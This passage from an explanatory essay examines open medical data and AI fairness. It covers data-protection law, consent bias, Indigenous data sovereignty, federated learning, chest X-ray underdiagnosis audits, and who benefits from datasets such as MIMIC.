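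This would remove several of the vetoes. The hospital's managers could no longer refuse to share data out of fear of blame or in the hope of selling it. But most of the research rules do not take effect until March 2029, and those for genetic and some other data do not take effect until March 2031. Patients will be able to opt out, and countries outside the EU cannot join the shared research network until the mid-2030s.

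### Rules that pull in opposite directions

The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, to use data that is relevant, "sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible. The data must also suit the people and places the system is meant for. This comes close to writing the data-first view into law. But developers need to know patients' ethnicity to check for ethnic bias. The GDPR makes this information hard to collect, and French law allows organisations to record it only in narrow circumstances.

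Article 10(5) of the Act addresses part of this conflict by letting developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymous data, would not be enough. They must keep the sensitive data secure, may not pass it to anyone else, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias.

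Those conditions protect patients, but they also prevent developers from using data that others have already collected. Suppose a company spends a year collecting the ethnicity of 5,000 patients and finds that its model misses sepsis in Roma patients. It can correct the model, but it cannot use this permission to share the ethnicity data with a competitor or an outside auditor. Each company has to collect its own data, and patients have to answer the same sensitive questions again.

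In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the permission to other AI systems and postponing the requirements for high-risk systems. In December, it also proposed that these requirements should not apply directly to medical devices. Without these changes, the requirements would apply to AI in medical devices from August 2027.

| Rule | What it means for the hospital's records | Position in December 2026 |
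|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | It can release them once de-identified | In force |
| US limits on bulk data | It may have to exclude users linked to six countries | In force |
| GDPR | It needs a legal exception unless the records are anonymous | In force |
| European Health Data Space | It must make many records available to approved researchers | Research use mostly begins in March 2029 |
| AI Act, for medical devices | Developers need representative data | Applies from August 2027 at the earliest |

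### Changes to US federal datasets since 2025

Governments hold much of the data that shows which patients a dataset leaves out. At the end of January 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) took down many web pages and datasets, including a long-running survey of teenagers' health. It was responding to an executive order by President Trump that directed agencies to recognise only two sexes and to stop using the term "gender identity". A group of doctors sued, and in February a judge ordered the government to restore many of the pages.

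Janet Freilich and Aaron Kesselheim reported in the *Lancet* in July 2025 that agencies had substantially altered 114 of the 232 federal health datasets they modified early that year. In 106 of these, the agency had replaced the word "gender" with "sex", usually without recording the change in the dataset's public log.

If a survey asked people for their gender, relabeling that column "sex" makes it inaccurate, even if the values are unchanged. A researcher who then compares it with hospital records of sex will count some transgender people in the wrong group. Agencies also dropped questions on gender identity from several national surveys, so researchers will not be able to use future data from those surveys to check how a model performs for transgender patients.

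Staff cuts threatened other data. In April 2025, the CDC put on leave the team that ran its main survey of new mothers. That survey was one of the few national sources on what happens to Black and white women before and after they give birth.

Volunteers saved copies of many federal datasets before the data were altered. They could do this only because anyone could download the data. If the government had kept the same records in a secure research environment, outsiders could not have preserved the originals or compared them with the altered versions.

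### Who agrees to share

Asking every patient for consent respects their wishes, but those who agree may differ from those who do not. The Canadian Stroke Network found this when nurses asked patients or their families for permission to include them in a new national registry. Jack Tu and colleagues reported in 2004 that only 39% of eligible patients joined in the first phase and 51% in the second. Among patients who joined, 6.9% died in hospital, compared with 21.7% of those who did not. Many of the sickest had died or left before a nurse could ask.

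Suppose half of all patients join the registry, and 6.9% of those who join die, compared with 21.7% of those who don't. The death rate among all patients is then 14.3%, but a model calibrated on the registry would predict 6.9%. Recruiting more volunteers in the same way would not correct the error, because the nurses would keep missing the same kind of patient.

Asking for consent can bias a dataset in a direction that is hard to predict. In 2009, Michelle Kho and colleagues reviewed 17 studies that had asked people for permission to use their medical records. About two-thirds of people agreed overall, but the share ranged from 37% to 93% across studies. Those who agreed often differed from those who refused in age, sex, race, income or health, but the differences varied between studies, so researchers cannot apply a standard correction.

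Using everyone's records unless they object loses far fewer people than asking each person to opt in. In England, about one patient in twenty has opted out of having their confidential records used for research and planning. But a low overall rate can hide a larger loss in one group. If a minority makes up 3% of patients, and 30% of them opt out compared with about 4% of everyone else, the overall opt-out rate is still about 5%.

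Patients' willingness to share data also depends on who will receive it. Jihoon Kim and colleagues (2019) surveyed 1,246 patients of two academic health systems in California. 4% refused to share anything with their own institution's researchers, while 28% refused to share with other non-profit institutions and 47% with companies. A survey that Seastedt and colleagues cite also found that patients preferred sharing with their own institution over companies. Most of its respondents wanted to know how researchers would use their information, and 70% wanted to see the results.

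This is a problem for supporters of open data, because a hospital cannot keep companies out once anyone can download its dataset. It could exclude them through registered access, but companies make most of the devices patients will encounter. If they cannot train or test those devices on the hospital's records, its patients may miss the benefit that justified sharing. The hospital could instead let companies test their products on its records without giving them copies, though patients might object to that as well.

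### When communities object

In 1990, researchers at Arizona State University began collecting blood from members of the Havasupai Tribe, who live in the Grand Canyon and have high rates of diabetes. The Havasupai understood that the research was about diabetes. Other researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's ancient migration. The migration research contradicted the tribe's own account of its origins. The university settled the dispute in 2010, paying $700,000 and returning the samples.

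Better de-identification would not have prevented this, because a paper about inbreeding among the Havasupai affects every member, including those who never gave blood. Supporters of Indigenous data sovereignty therefore argue that a people should have authority over data about them as a group, in addition to each person's right to consent. In 2019, an international group of Indigenous researchers set out the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics). The Navajo Nation had already gone further in 2002 by suspending genetic research on its land.

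Tribal control over data sharing has drawbacks. A model trained without Navajo patients may serve them badly, and individuals who want to take part may be unable to do so through a tribe that has refused. It is also sometimes unclear who speaks for a group, especially for people who live far from its institutions. Tribes still have reason to want this control, since the Havasupai trusted researchers and gained little from it.

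Evertsz and colleagues reviewed 26 articles on how researchers, fieldworkers, research participants, community representatives and officials in low- and middle-income countries view the sharing of health research data. The most common concern was that scientists in rich countries would take the data and keep the benefits. All 26 articles described a lack of money, staff or equipment as an obstacle. Some researchers in these countries do research in their own time and partly at their own expense, without reliable internet access or money for software. If a funder makes them publish their data quickly, a better-equipped team abroad may analyse it first.

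Some of the people in these articles wanted open access, but many thought it could do harm and preferred controlled access, with a delay to give local researchers time to publish. Most wanted authorship or something equally valuable in return for their data, not just an acknowledgement. They also wanted the research to address local health needs and the results to come back to the community. Some preferred local collaborations that build regional skills, while others wanted international ones for the training and reputation. Some community representatives were happy for the benefits to go to the wider public.

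Evertsz and colleagues conclude that sharing with few restrictions risks "perpetuating a neocolonial dynamic". The evidence is mostly about what people fear or have experienced, and only one of the 26 articles reviewed was a quantitative survey. Twenty-three had at least one author from an institution in a rich country, and the search covered only work in English. None of the three reviewers is from a low- or middle-income country, which they acknowledge.

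Pisani and colleagues looked in their own work for evidence that sharing data had damaged the careers of researchers in poorer countries. They found none, and said that sharing had brought them more collaborators. But they admit that they were "hardly an unbiased sample", since they had come together because sharing had worked for them. All of the group's members who work in Africa belonged to networks where outsiders analysed data together with the people who had collected it. Even in these networks, later papers still very often had first and last authors from rich countries.

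The two accounts may describe different kinds of sharing. The success Pisani and colleagues describe came from networks with rules about who does what, which is close to what the people in Evertsz and colleagues' review want. Pisani and colleagues also thought that outsiders would find it difficult to get ahead of the original researchers, because badly documented files are hard to understand. That protection is weaker now that AI agents can do much of the cleaning and analysis.

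Many of the researchers in Evertsz and colleagues' review would agree with Seastedt and colleagues that being left out of the data harms poorer countries, but they want a say in the terms for taking part. A hospital in Kampala could reasonably accept a two-year delay before release if the alternative is never sharing its data.

### Federated learning

Some of these objections are to handing over copies of records, and federated learning avoids that. A coordinator sends the same starting model to every hospital. Each hospital trains it on its own patients and returns only the changed coefficients. The coordinator averages them, sends the result back, and repeats the process until the model stops improving. The usual average gives each hospital weight according to its number of records:

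joint coefficient = Σ (hospital's records / all records) × hospital's coefficient

Suppose a large hospital with 9,000 patients estimates a coefficient of 0.5 for some risk factor, and a small one with 1,000 patients estimates 0.9. The average, weighted by number of patients, is 0.54. If the small hospital treats most of the region's Black patients, those patients have little more influence on the result than they would in an ordinary pooled dataset. If someone notices the problem, the coordinator can give the small hospital more weight.

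Federated learning can produce good models. In 2021, Ittai Dayan and colleagues used it to predict how much oxygen COVID-19 patients would need, with data from 20 institutions around the world. The joint model's average AUC across the sites was 16% higher than that of models trained at a single site. This comparison does not show how the joint model would perform against one trained on pooled records.

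Federated learning solves a narrower problem than its supporters sometimes suggest. The shared coefficients can reveal information about patients, and researchers have reconstructed training images from model updates in laboratory tests. Adding noise protects against this but reduces accuracy, mostly for small groups. Nobody can check the combined records for wrong labels or misleading oximeter readings, as outsiders did with MIMIC. Each hospital also needs its own computers, engineers and records in a common format. A clinic that keeps its notes on paper cannot take part, and its patients may be among those most needed in the training data.

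### Secure research environments

A secure research environment also keeps the data where it is, but approved researchers can work on individual records there. Before any results leave the environment, staff or software check them for anything that could identify a patient. This allows much more than federated learning does, because researchers can examine odd records, correct labels and compare groups directly.

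OpenSAFELY, which covers most family doctors' records in England, lets researchers analyse these records without seeing them. Researchers write their code on artificial data, and the system runs it on the real records. It also publishes a log of all the code, so anyone can check what they did. These safeguards make snooping very difficult, but not seeing the records also makes it harder to spot unexpected errors in them.

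Restrictions on publishing results can hinder fairness research. All of Us does not let researchers publish counts of between 1 and 20 people. If a model misses five of 20 ill patients from a minority, the researcher can see the failure but cannot publish those figures. The rule protects the patients, but it hides results for the groups too small to appear in other datasets. Combining several small groups would get around the limit, but the combined figures would not show which group the model fails.

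Secure environments also exclude some people who could use open data. Denmark, for example, lets foreign researchers use its national registers only through an approved Danish institution. Elsewhere a researcher may need an employer who can sign a legal agreement, money for computing time and a reliable internet connection. Every user also depends on a single owner, which can close the platform, as UK Biobank did in 2026.

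The hospital with 40,000 patients could do something simpler than either system: keep its records, invite developers to send in their models, and report how well each one works for Black and white patients. That would avoid most of the legal problems and catch some bad models before they were used on patients. It would not give a developer in Kampala any training data, however, and someone at the hospital would have to clean the records and run the tests, which the doctor would still need to ask the managers to fund.

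## What open datasets have produced, and for whom

A hospital that publishes its records could make care fairer in three ways. Outsiders could use the records to check whether models work equally well for different groups. Researchers who have no patient data could use them to build models. Hospitals elsewhere might follow the example and publish records of patients whom existing datasets leave out. Outsiders have used open data to check models, but it is much less clear that open data has produced better models for patients in poorer countries or for neglected groups in rich ones.

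### An audit of chest X-ray models

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained networks on the MIMIC, CheXpert and NIH X-rays separately and on all three combined (707,626 images from 129,819 patients). They focused on the label "no finding", which means that an X-ray shows none of the listed diseases. A network underdiagnoses an ill patient when it predicts "no finding". If a hospital used the network to decide whose X-ray a doctor should look at first, that patient would go to the back of the queue.

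The CheXpert and NIH data in the study gave only patients' age and sex. Matching the MIMIC X-rays to a second open dataset, MIMIC-IV, added race and insurance. This left out about 100,000 X-rays, because the hospital had collected those details only from patients admitted to intensive care.

In MIMIC, the network underdiagnosed women, Black and Hispanic patients, patients under 20, and patients on Medicaid (public insurance for people with low incomes) more often than other groups. Patients who belonged to two of these groups often had even higher underdiagnosis rates. Women and younger patients also had the highest underdiagnosis rates in CheXpert and in the combined data. In the NIH data, men and patients over 80 had the highest rates, though that dataset has very few patients over 80.

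An earlier audit, *CheXclusion* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues, 2020), found the smallest gaps in a model trained on data from several sources and suggested pooling data as one way to reduce bias. The 2021 audit shows that pooling did not eliminate the bias.

### The dispute over what the gaps mean

The groups with more underdiagnosis generally had less overdiagnosis, where a network labels a healthy patient as diseased. Random mistakes would have raised both rates, so Seyyed-Kalantari and her co-authors concluded that the networks were selectively labeling patients in these groups as healthy.

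Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) replied in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* that the audit could not establish this, partly because disease rates differ between groups. In CheXpert, 7% to 9% of women over 40 have no finding, depending on race, compared with 14% to 21% of women under 40.

Suppose an X-ray looks fairly clear, which multiplies the odds of "no finding" by six. For an older woman from a group in which 8% have no finding, the odds rise from 0.087 to 0.52, a probability of 34%. For a younger woman from a group in which 20% have no finding, they rise from 0.25 to 1.5, a probability of 60%. With a single cut-off at 50%, the network labels only the younger woman healthy. It therefore misses ill younger women with X-rays like this but catches ill older women with identical images. It also raises fewer false alarms among younger women.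 Different disease rates can thus produce the pattern that the audit treated as a sign of selective bias.

Developers can correct for disease rates by resampling the data or adjusting thresholds, but these methods don't correct wrong labels. If doctors missed disease in 20 of 100 ill Black patients and the network misses the same 20, a test against the doctors' labels shows no errors. Bernhardt and colleagues see a contradiction in the audit, which blames biased training labels but measures the networks against test labels from the same source.

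This point counts less against the audit than it may seem, because a network that correctly spotted those 20 patients would appear to overdiagnose Black patients, and the audit found underdiagnosis. Other labelling errors could still have created the gap. CheXpert's labelling software scored only 0.76 against radiologists for "no finding", on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022), in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, separately objected that such audits must allow for confounding, meaning other differences between the groups that also affect the results. The original team replied to both critiques together in *Nature Medicine* that year. In their 2021 paper, they had already acknowledged that the labels might contain doctors' biases and that nobody had checked the labelling software separately for each group. They had also argued that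 unequal underdiagnosis is harmful even when disease rates explain it, since the patients still go untreated. That is a good reason not to use such a model unchanged, but a hospital needs to know what causes the disparity before it can choose a remedy.

Later work supports parts of both positions. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) resampled test images from CheXpert and MIMIC so that racial groups had similar ages and disease rates. This removed some, but not all, of the gaps in error rates.

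*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* showed that networks can identify a patient's race from a chest X-ray, which raised fears that disease models use race. Glocker and colleagues also questioned whether this follows, because a network's internal numbers can contain information that its final layer does not use. For example, a network that sorts objects by colour might also record their shape in its internal numbers. A researcher could train a new final layer to read the shape, but this would not show that shape had influenced the sorting.

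*Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) reports that differences in how technicians take X-rays help networks recognise race, and that mitigating these differences reduces underdiagnosis bias.

*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested a model on 666 CheXpert images labelled by radiologists rather than software. The model had learned from X-rays and their written reports, without disease labels. It was about as accurate as three other radiologists, with an AUC of 0.938 for fluid around the lungs, but its gaps between demographic groups were larger than theirs. Errors by labelling software therefore cannot explain all such gaps. The test did not equalise disease rates, and 666 images can include only a few ill patients from the smallest groups.

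One benefit of open data here was that critics could get the same images and test their objections. But Seyyed-Kalantari's team audited networks it had trained itself, not products that hospitals had bought. Outsiders can also audit other people's models if they have access to them. RSNA's *AI Chest X-ray Model Analysis Reveals Race and Sex Bias* (2023) describes a test of a chest X-ray foundation model on 127,118 images. The test found significant differences between men and women and between Asian and Black patients.

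### Who writes the papers

In *The Power of Open Health Data*, Gorijavolu, Armengol de la Hoz and colleagues (2026) studied who does research with open data. They collected 30,049 papers published up to the end of 2025 that cited MIMIC, UK Biobank, OpenSAFELY or All of Us. They identified authors' countries from their affiliations and inferred their gender from first names. In the table, LMIC means low- and middle-income countries. The last author of a paper is usually its senior researcher.

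| | MIMIC | UK Biobank | OpenSAFELY | All of Us |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers citing it | 9,924 | 11,803 | 6,256 | 2,066 |
| Funding, millions of dollars | 14.4 | 525.5 | 53.7 | 2,160 |
| Authors in LMICs | 41.8% | 22.9% | 17.4% | 4.3% |
| Last authors in LMICs | 41.5% | 26.7% | 21.9% | 3.0% |
| Women among all authors | 31.8% | 38.6% | 41.7% | 43.2% |
| Women among last authors | 27.4% | 31.3% | 34.6% | 37.6% |

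Researchers in poorer countries seem to lead work on MIMIC as often as they take part in it. Easy access probably helps, since MIMIC is free, requires only an online course, and is small enough to analyse on a personal computer. Its organisers have also held datathons, where doctors and programmers analyse the data together, in more than 30 countries. All of Us, by contrast, requires institutional agreements and keeps its data on a cloud platform.

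The repositories also have different purposes. All of Us was created to study Americans, so one would expect Americans to use it most. MIMIC has become a standard test for new algorithms, and 43.3% of the papers citing it are in computer science, where men write most papers. This probably explains much of why women make up a low share of its authors. Its large share of authors in LMICs doesn't explain the gap, because women made up 36.4% of first authors in those countries and 30.0% in rich ones.

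Funding is even harder to compare. MIMIC has 689 citing papers per million dollars spent on it, and All of Us has one. But MIMIC reuses records that a hospital made while treating patients, whereas All of Us has to find volunteers, collect their blood, sequence their genomes and work with their communities. Gorijavolu and colleagues could not separate those costs from the cost of preparing data, so comparing papers per dollar favors datasets that reuse existing records over those that recruit participants.

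The 41.8% figure also combines researchers at wealthy universities in Shanghai with researchers in Kampala, because the World Bank counts China as a middle-income country. PhysioNet now blocks users in China from some of its datasets, which could lower MIMIC's share in future. Citing a dataset also doesn't necessarily mean using it. A well-known paper on OpenSAFELY reports risk factors for death from COVID-19, and people in many countries could cite that result without running code on the platform. This may be why OpenSAFELY's citing papers come from 148 countries, the most of the four.

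Charpignon, Celi and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity and inclusion*, compared 2,307 papers on AI in intensive care that used the open datasets MIMIC or eICU with 2,912 that used only private data, all from 2010 to 2022. At least one author worked in a low- or middle-income country in 10.1% of the open-data papers and 6.2% of the others. Among US authors, 8.6% of those using open data worked at minority-serving institutions, such as historically Black universities, compared with 5.6% of those using private data. Women made up a smaller share of the authors using open data (27.8%) than of those using only private data (30.8%).

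The difference for LMICs is fairly fragile. Many papers lacked information on authors' countries, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers assumed that none of those papers had an LMIC author. Charpignon and colleagues also say they have not shown cause and effect. A university with little money may be more likely both to use free data and to employ people from under-represented groups.

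The two studies give very different estimates of how many users work in LMICs. Charpignon and colleagues put the share of authors at 6.7% for MIMIC and eICU together, about a sixth of the later figure for MIMIC. Their data end three years earlier, and they included only papers on AI in intensive care that used the datasets. Those differences might not fully explain the gap. Treating China differently could also contribute, though this isn't stated in either paper. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, it is safer to rely on the direction of the results than on their size. Leo Celi, an author of both studies, also co-wrote the papers that introduced MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, so some of the evidence comes from people with a stake in MIMIC's success.

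### Researchers in Kampala, patients in Boston

Even if the higher figure is right, it is a count of authors, not patients. Gorijavolu and colleagues warn that researchers in low- and middle-income countries who use MIMIC are studying mostly insured, urban Americans at one Boston hospital. Leading such a study can advance a researcher's career without producing anything that works in their own country.

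Charpignon and colleagues note that sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is most common and most deadly in sub-Saharan Africa and other poorer regions, yet more than 75% of the clinical studies behind the 2021 treatment guidelines took place in rich countries. If a doctor in Kampala used MIMIC to build a model that predicts sepsis from blood tests repeated every few hours, a ward that can afford only one test a day would lack most of the model's inputs. The model would also have learned from very few patients with malaria, which can look like sepsis. The doctor would gain a publication and useful skills, but the patients would still have no model that fits them.

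The skills may be very useful if the doctor later has local records to use them on. Data from Boston improved predictions in Dresden when few Dresden patients were available, so a model built on MIMIC might be a reasonable starting point elsewhere, but adapting and testing it in Kampala would still require local records. Gorijavolu and colleagues suggest judging open data partly by whether its users go on to build datasets in their own health systems.

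### How MIMIC began, and which datasets followed

MIMIC grew out of a researcher's need for data. *Making Big Data Useful for Health Care* (Badawi, Brennan and colleagues, 2014) describes how Roger Mark's team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was developing software in the 1980s to detect abnormal heart rhythms. Researchers then usually kept their data to themselves. Mark's team collected electrocardiograms (ECGs) from a Boston hospital, added more than 100,000 annotations by hand, and gave the collection away.

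Other teams competed to get the best results on the same recordings, and the US government eventually included them in its requirements for evaluating commercial algorithms. Mark's team later created PhysioNet and MIMIC, whose first version appeared in 1997. By 2014, MIMIC covered more than 60,000 intensive-care stays and PhysioNet had over 50,000 registered users.

Hospitals elsewhere appear to have followed the example. In 2020, a children's hospital in Hangzhou, China, released an intensive-care database of 12,881 patients, structured much like MIMIC. The table lists this and other open collections from outside rich countries.

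| Collection | Country | Size |
|---|---|---|
| CODE-15%, ECGs | Brazil | 345,779 recordings from 233,770 patients |
| BRSET, photographs of the retina | Brazil | 16,266 images from 8,524 patients |
| Blood and urine tests from a national survey | Brazil | 8,952 people |
| Ultrasound videos of the pancreas | Colombia | 55 patients |
| PIC, paediatric intensive care | China | 12,881 patients |
| VinDr, chest X-rays used in the 2025 foundation-model audit | Vietnam | 5,323 images |
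| BraTS-Africa, brain tumour scans | Nigeria | About 150 patients |

Some of these collections are large, but large datasets are not always widely used. Restrepo and colleagues counted how many papers in their Latin American review used each of 38 existing datasets. DATASUS was by far the most used, and most of the others appeared in only one paper. Only 23 of the 141 papers had created their own dataset. Most authors relied on data published by governments and international bodies, so the region's researchers, like MIMIC's users, were mainly reusing data.

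CODE-15% has had a more promising use as a main source of data for PhysioNet's 2025 public competition, in which teams tried to detect Chagas disease from ECGs. Chagas is a parasitic infection that mostly affects poor people in Latin America and can damage the heart. Blood tests can confirm it, but there are too few to test everyone, so a model that picked out the most likely cases could be valuable.

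The competition also shows how hard it is to get the right data. The Chagas diagnoses in CODE-15% were self-reported. The organisers added confirmed cases from another Brazilian study and uninfected patients from a European collection. A network could therefore gain accuracy by recognising where a recording came from, as networks did with X-rays from two hospitals. A high score would not show that a model finds more cases in a Brazilian clinic.

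VinDr, a Vietnamese X-ray dataset, includes readings by three radiologists, so the 2025 audit could compare its model with doctors on Vietnamese patients as well as Americans. BraTS-Africa has supplied scans for an international competition on outlining tumours, but its 150 patients are too few to show much about differences between groups.

### Flawed data that everyone uses

Datasets that are easy to get attract researchers even when the data suit the question badly. The NIH X-rays come from a research hospital that admits only patients with an illness under study there. MIMIC's X-rays over-represent emergency and intensive-care patients. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (June 2026), 60.5% of the MIMIC images came from portable machines, which technicians mostly use for patients too ill to travel to the radiology department.

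Faults can also go unnoticed for years. *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities*, published in April 2026, examined the NIH collection nine years after its release. X-rays taken from front to back had more than three times the odds of being labelled with consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid) as those taken from back to front. This does not prove the labels wrong, because sicker patients more often have X-rays taken from front to back. But a network could learn to recognise the view instead of the disease, and hundreds of teams may have trained networks on these images without checking for this.

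Researchers have reason to keep using a dataset with known faults, because they can then compare new results with old ones. The June 2026 study used CheXpert's labelling software on MIMIC's reports, years after Weng and colleagues, among others, had found widespread errors in labels of this kind. It kept the software's label for tubes and wires partly to match earlier audits. Each such decision is sensible, but together they can keep a faulty label in use for a long time.

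### Formulaic papers

Easy access also makes it easy to produce bad research. NHANES, a US government survey of health and nutrition, has hundreds of variables that anyone can download at once. *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science* describes how paper mills, businesses that produce research papers for sale, could exploit it. They can test every variable against every other and write up whatever looks significant. If someone tests 100 exposures against 50 diseases and none of them are related, about 250 of the 5,000 pairs will still look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold, and each could be written up as a paper.

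In *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (2025), Suchak, Aliu and colleagues reviewed 341 NHANES papers that each linked one factor to one condition. Many studied diseases with several interacting causes, did not correct for false discoveries, or did not explain why they used only part of the data. AI tools make such papers faster to produce.

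Some NHANES papers repeat one another. *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* found 411 papers that tested the same exposure and outcome as another paper, including six papers on each of three exposure-outcome pairs. The number of redundant papers rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled, from 2,535 to 5,182. Even in 2024, redundant papers were about 4% of the total.

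Requiring researchers to apply for access may not prevent the problem. *Journal of Global Health's Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories* describes similar worries about genetic studies that use UK Biobank, which is open only to approved researchers. The journal responded with reporting rules for papers based on public data. *More science friction for less science fiction* (Byrne and Stender, 2025) suggests ways for editors and reviewers to recognise formulaic papers, which have reportedly overwhelmed some journals.

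A journal that rejected most papers based on open data would save its reviewers time, but it would hurt researchers who have no other data, many of them in poorer countries. Asking authors to state their question in advance and check their result in a second dataset would exclude fewer honest researchers. Meeting these requirements would still be harder for a researcher in Kampala than for one in Boston, who may have access to a hospital's private records for the second check.

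### Whether patients have benefited

None of the studies described so far reports that an open dataset led to a tool shown to work better for an underserved group in actual care. To show this, researchers would have to use the tool in clinics and measure whether it improved diagnosis or health for that group. Audits and competitions use old records, and citation counts do not measure health.

The knee-pain model of Pierson and colleagues comes fairly close to showing that open data has benefited patients. Its X-rays and pain scores came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a US study that shares its data with outside researchers. But the researchers tested the model on existing records and did not follow patients whose treatment changed because of it. Open intensive-care data also helped document errors in pulse oximeters, though the FDA has not yet finalised its guidance on the devices.

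Mark's heart recordings show how open data can help patients even if no one builds a product from it. Once the government required makers to evaluate their algorithms on the collection, a company could no longer choose all its own test cases. A regulator could also require testing on X-rays or oximeter readings from patients whom earlier datasets left out. Before selling a product, its maker would then have to measure how well it works for those patients, even if the maker had never used the data for training.
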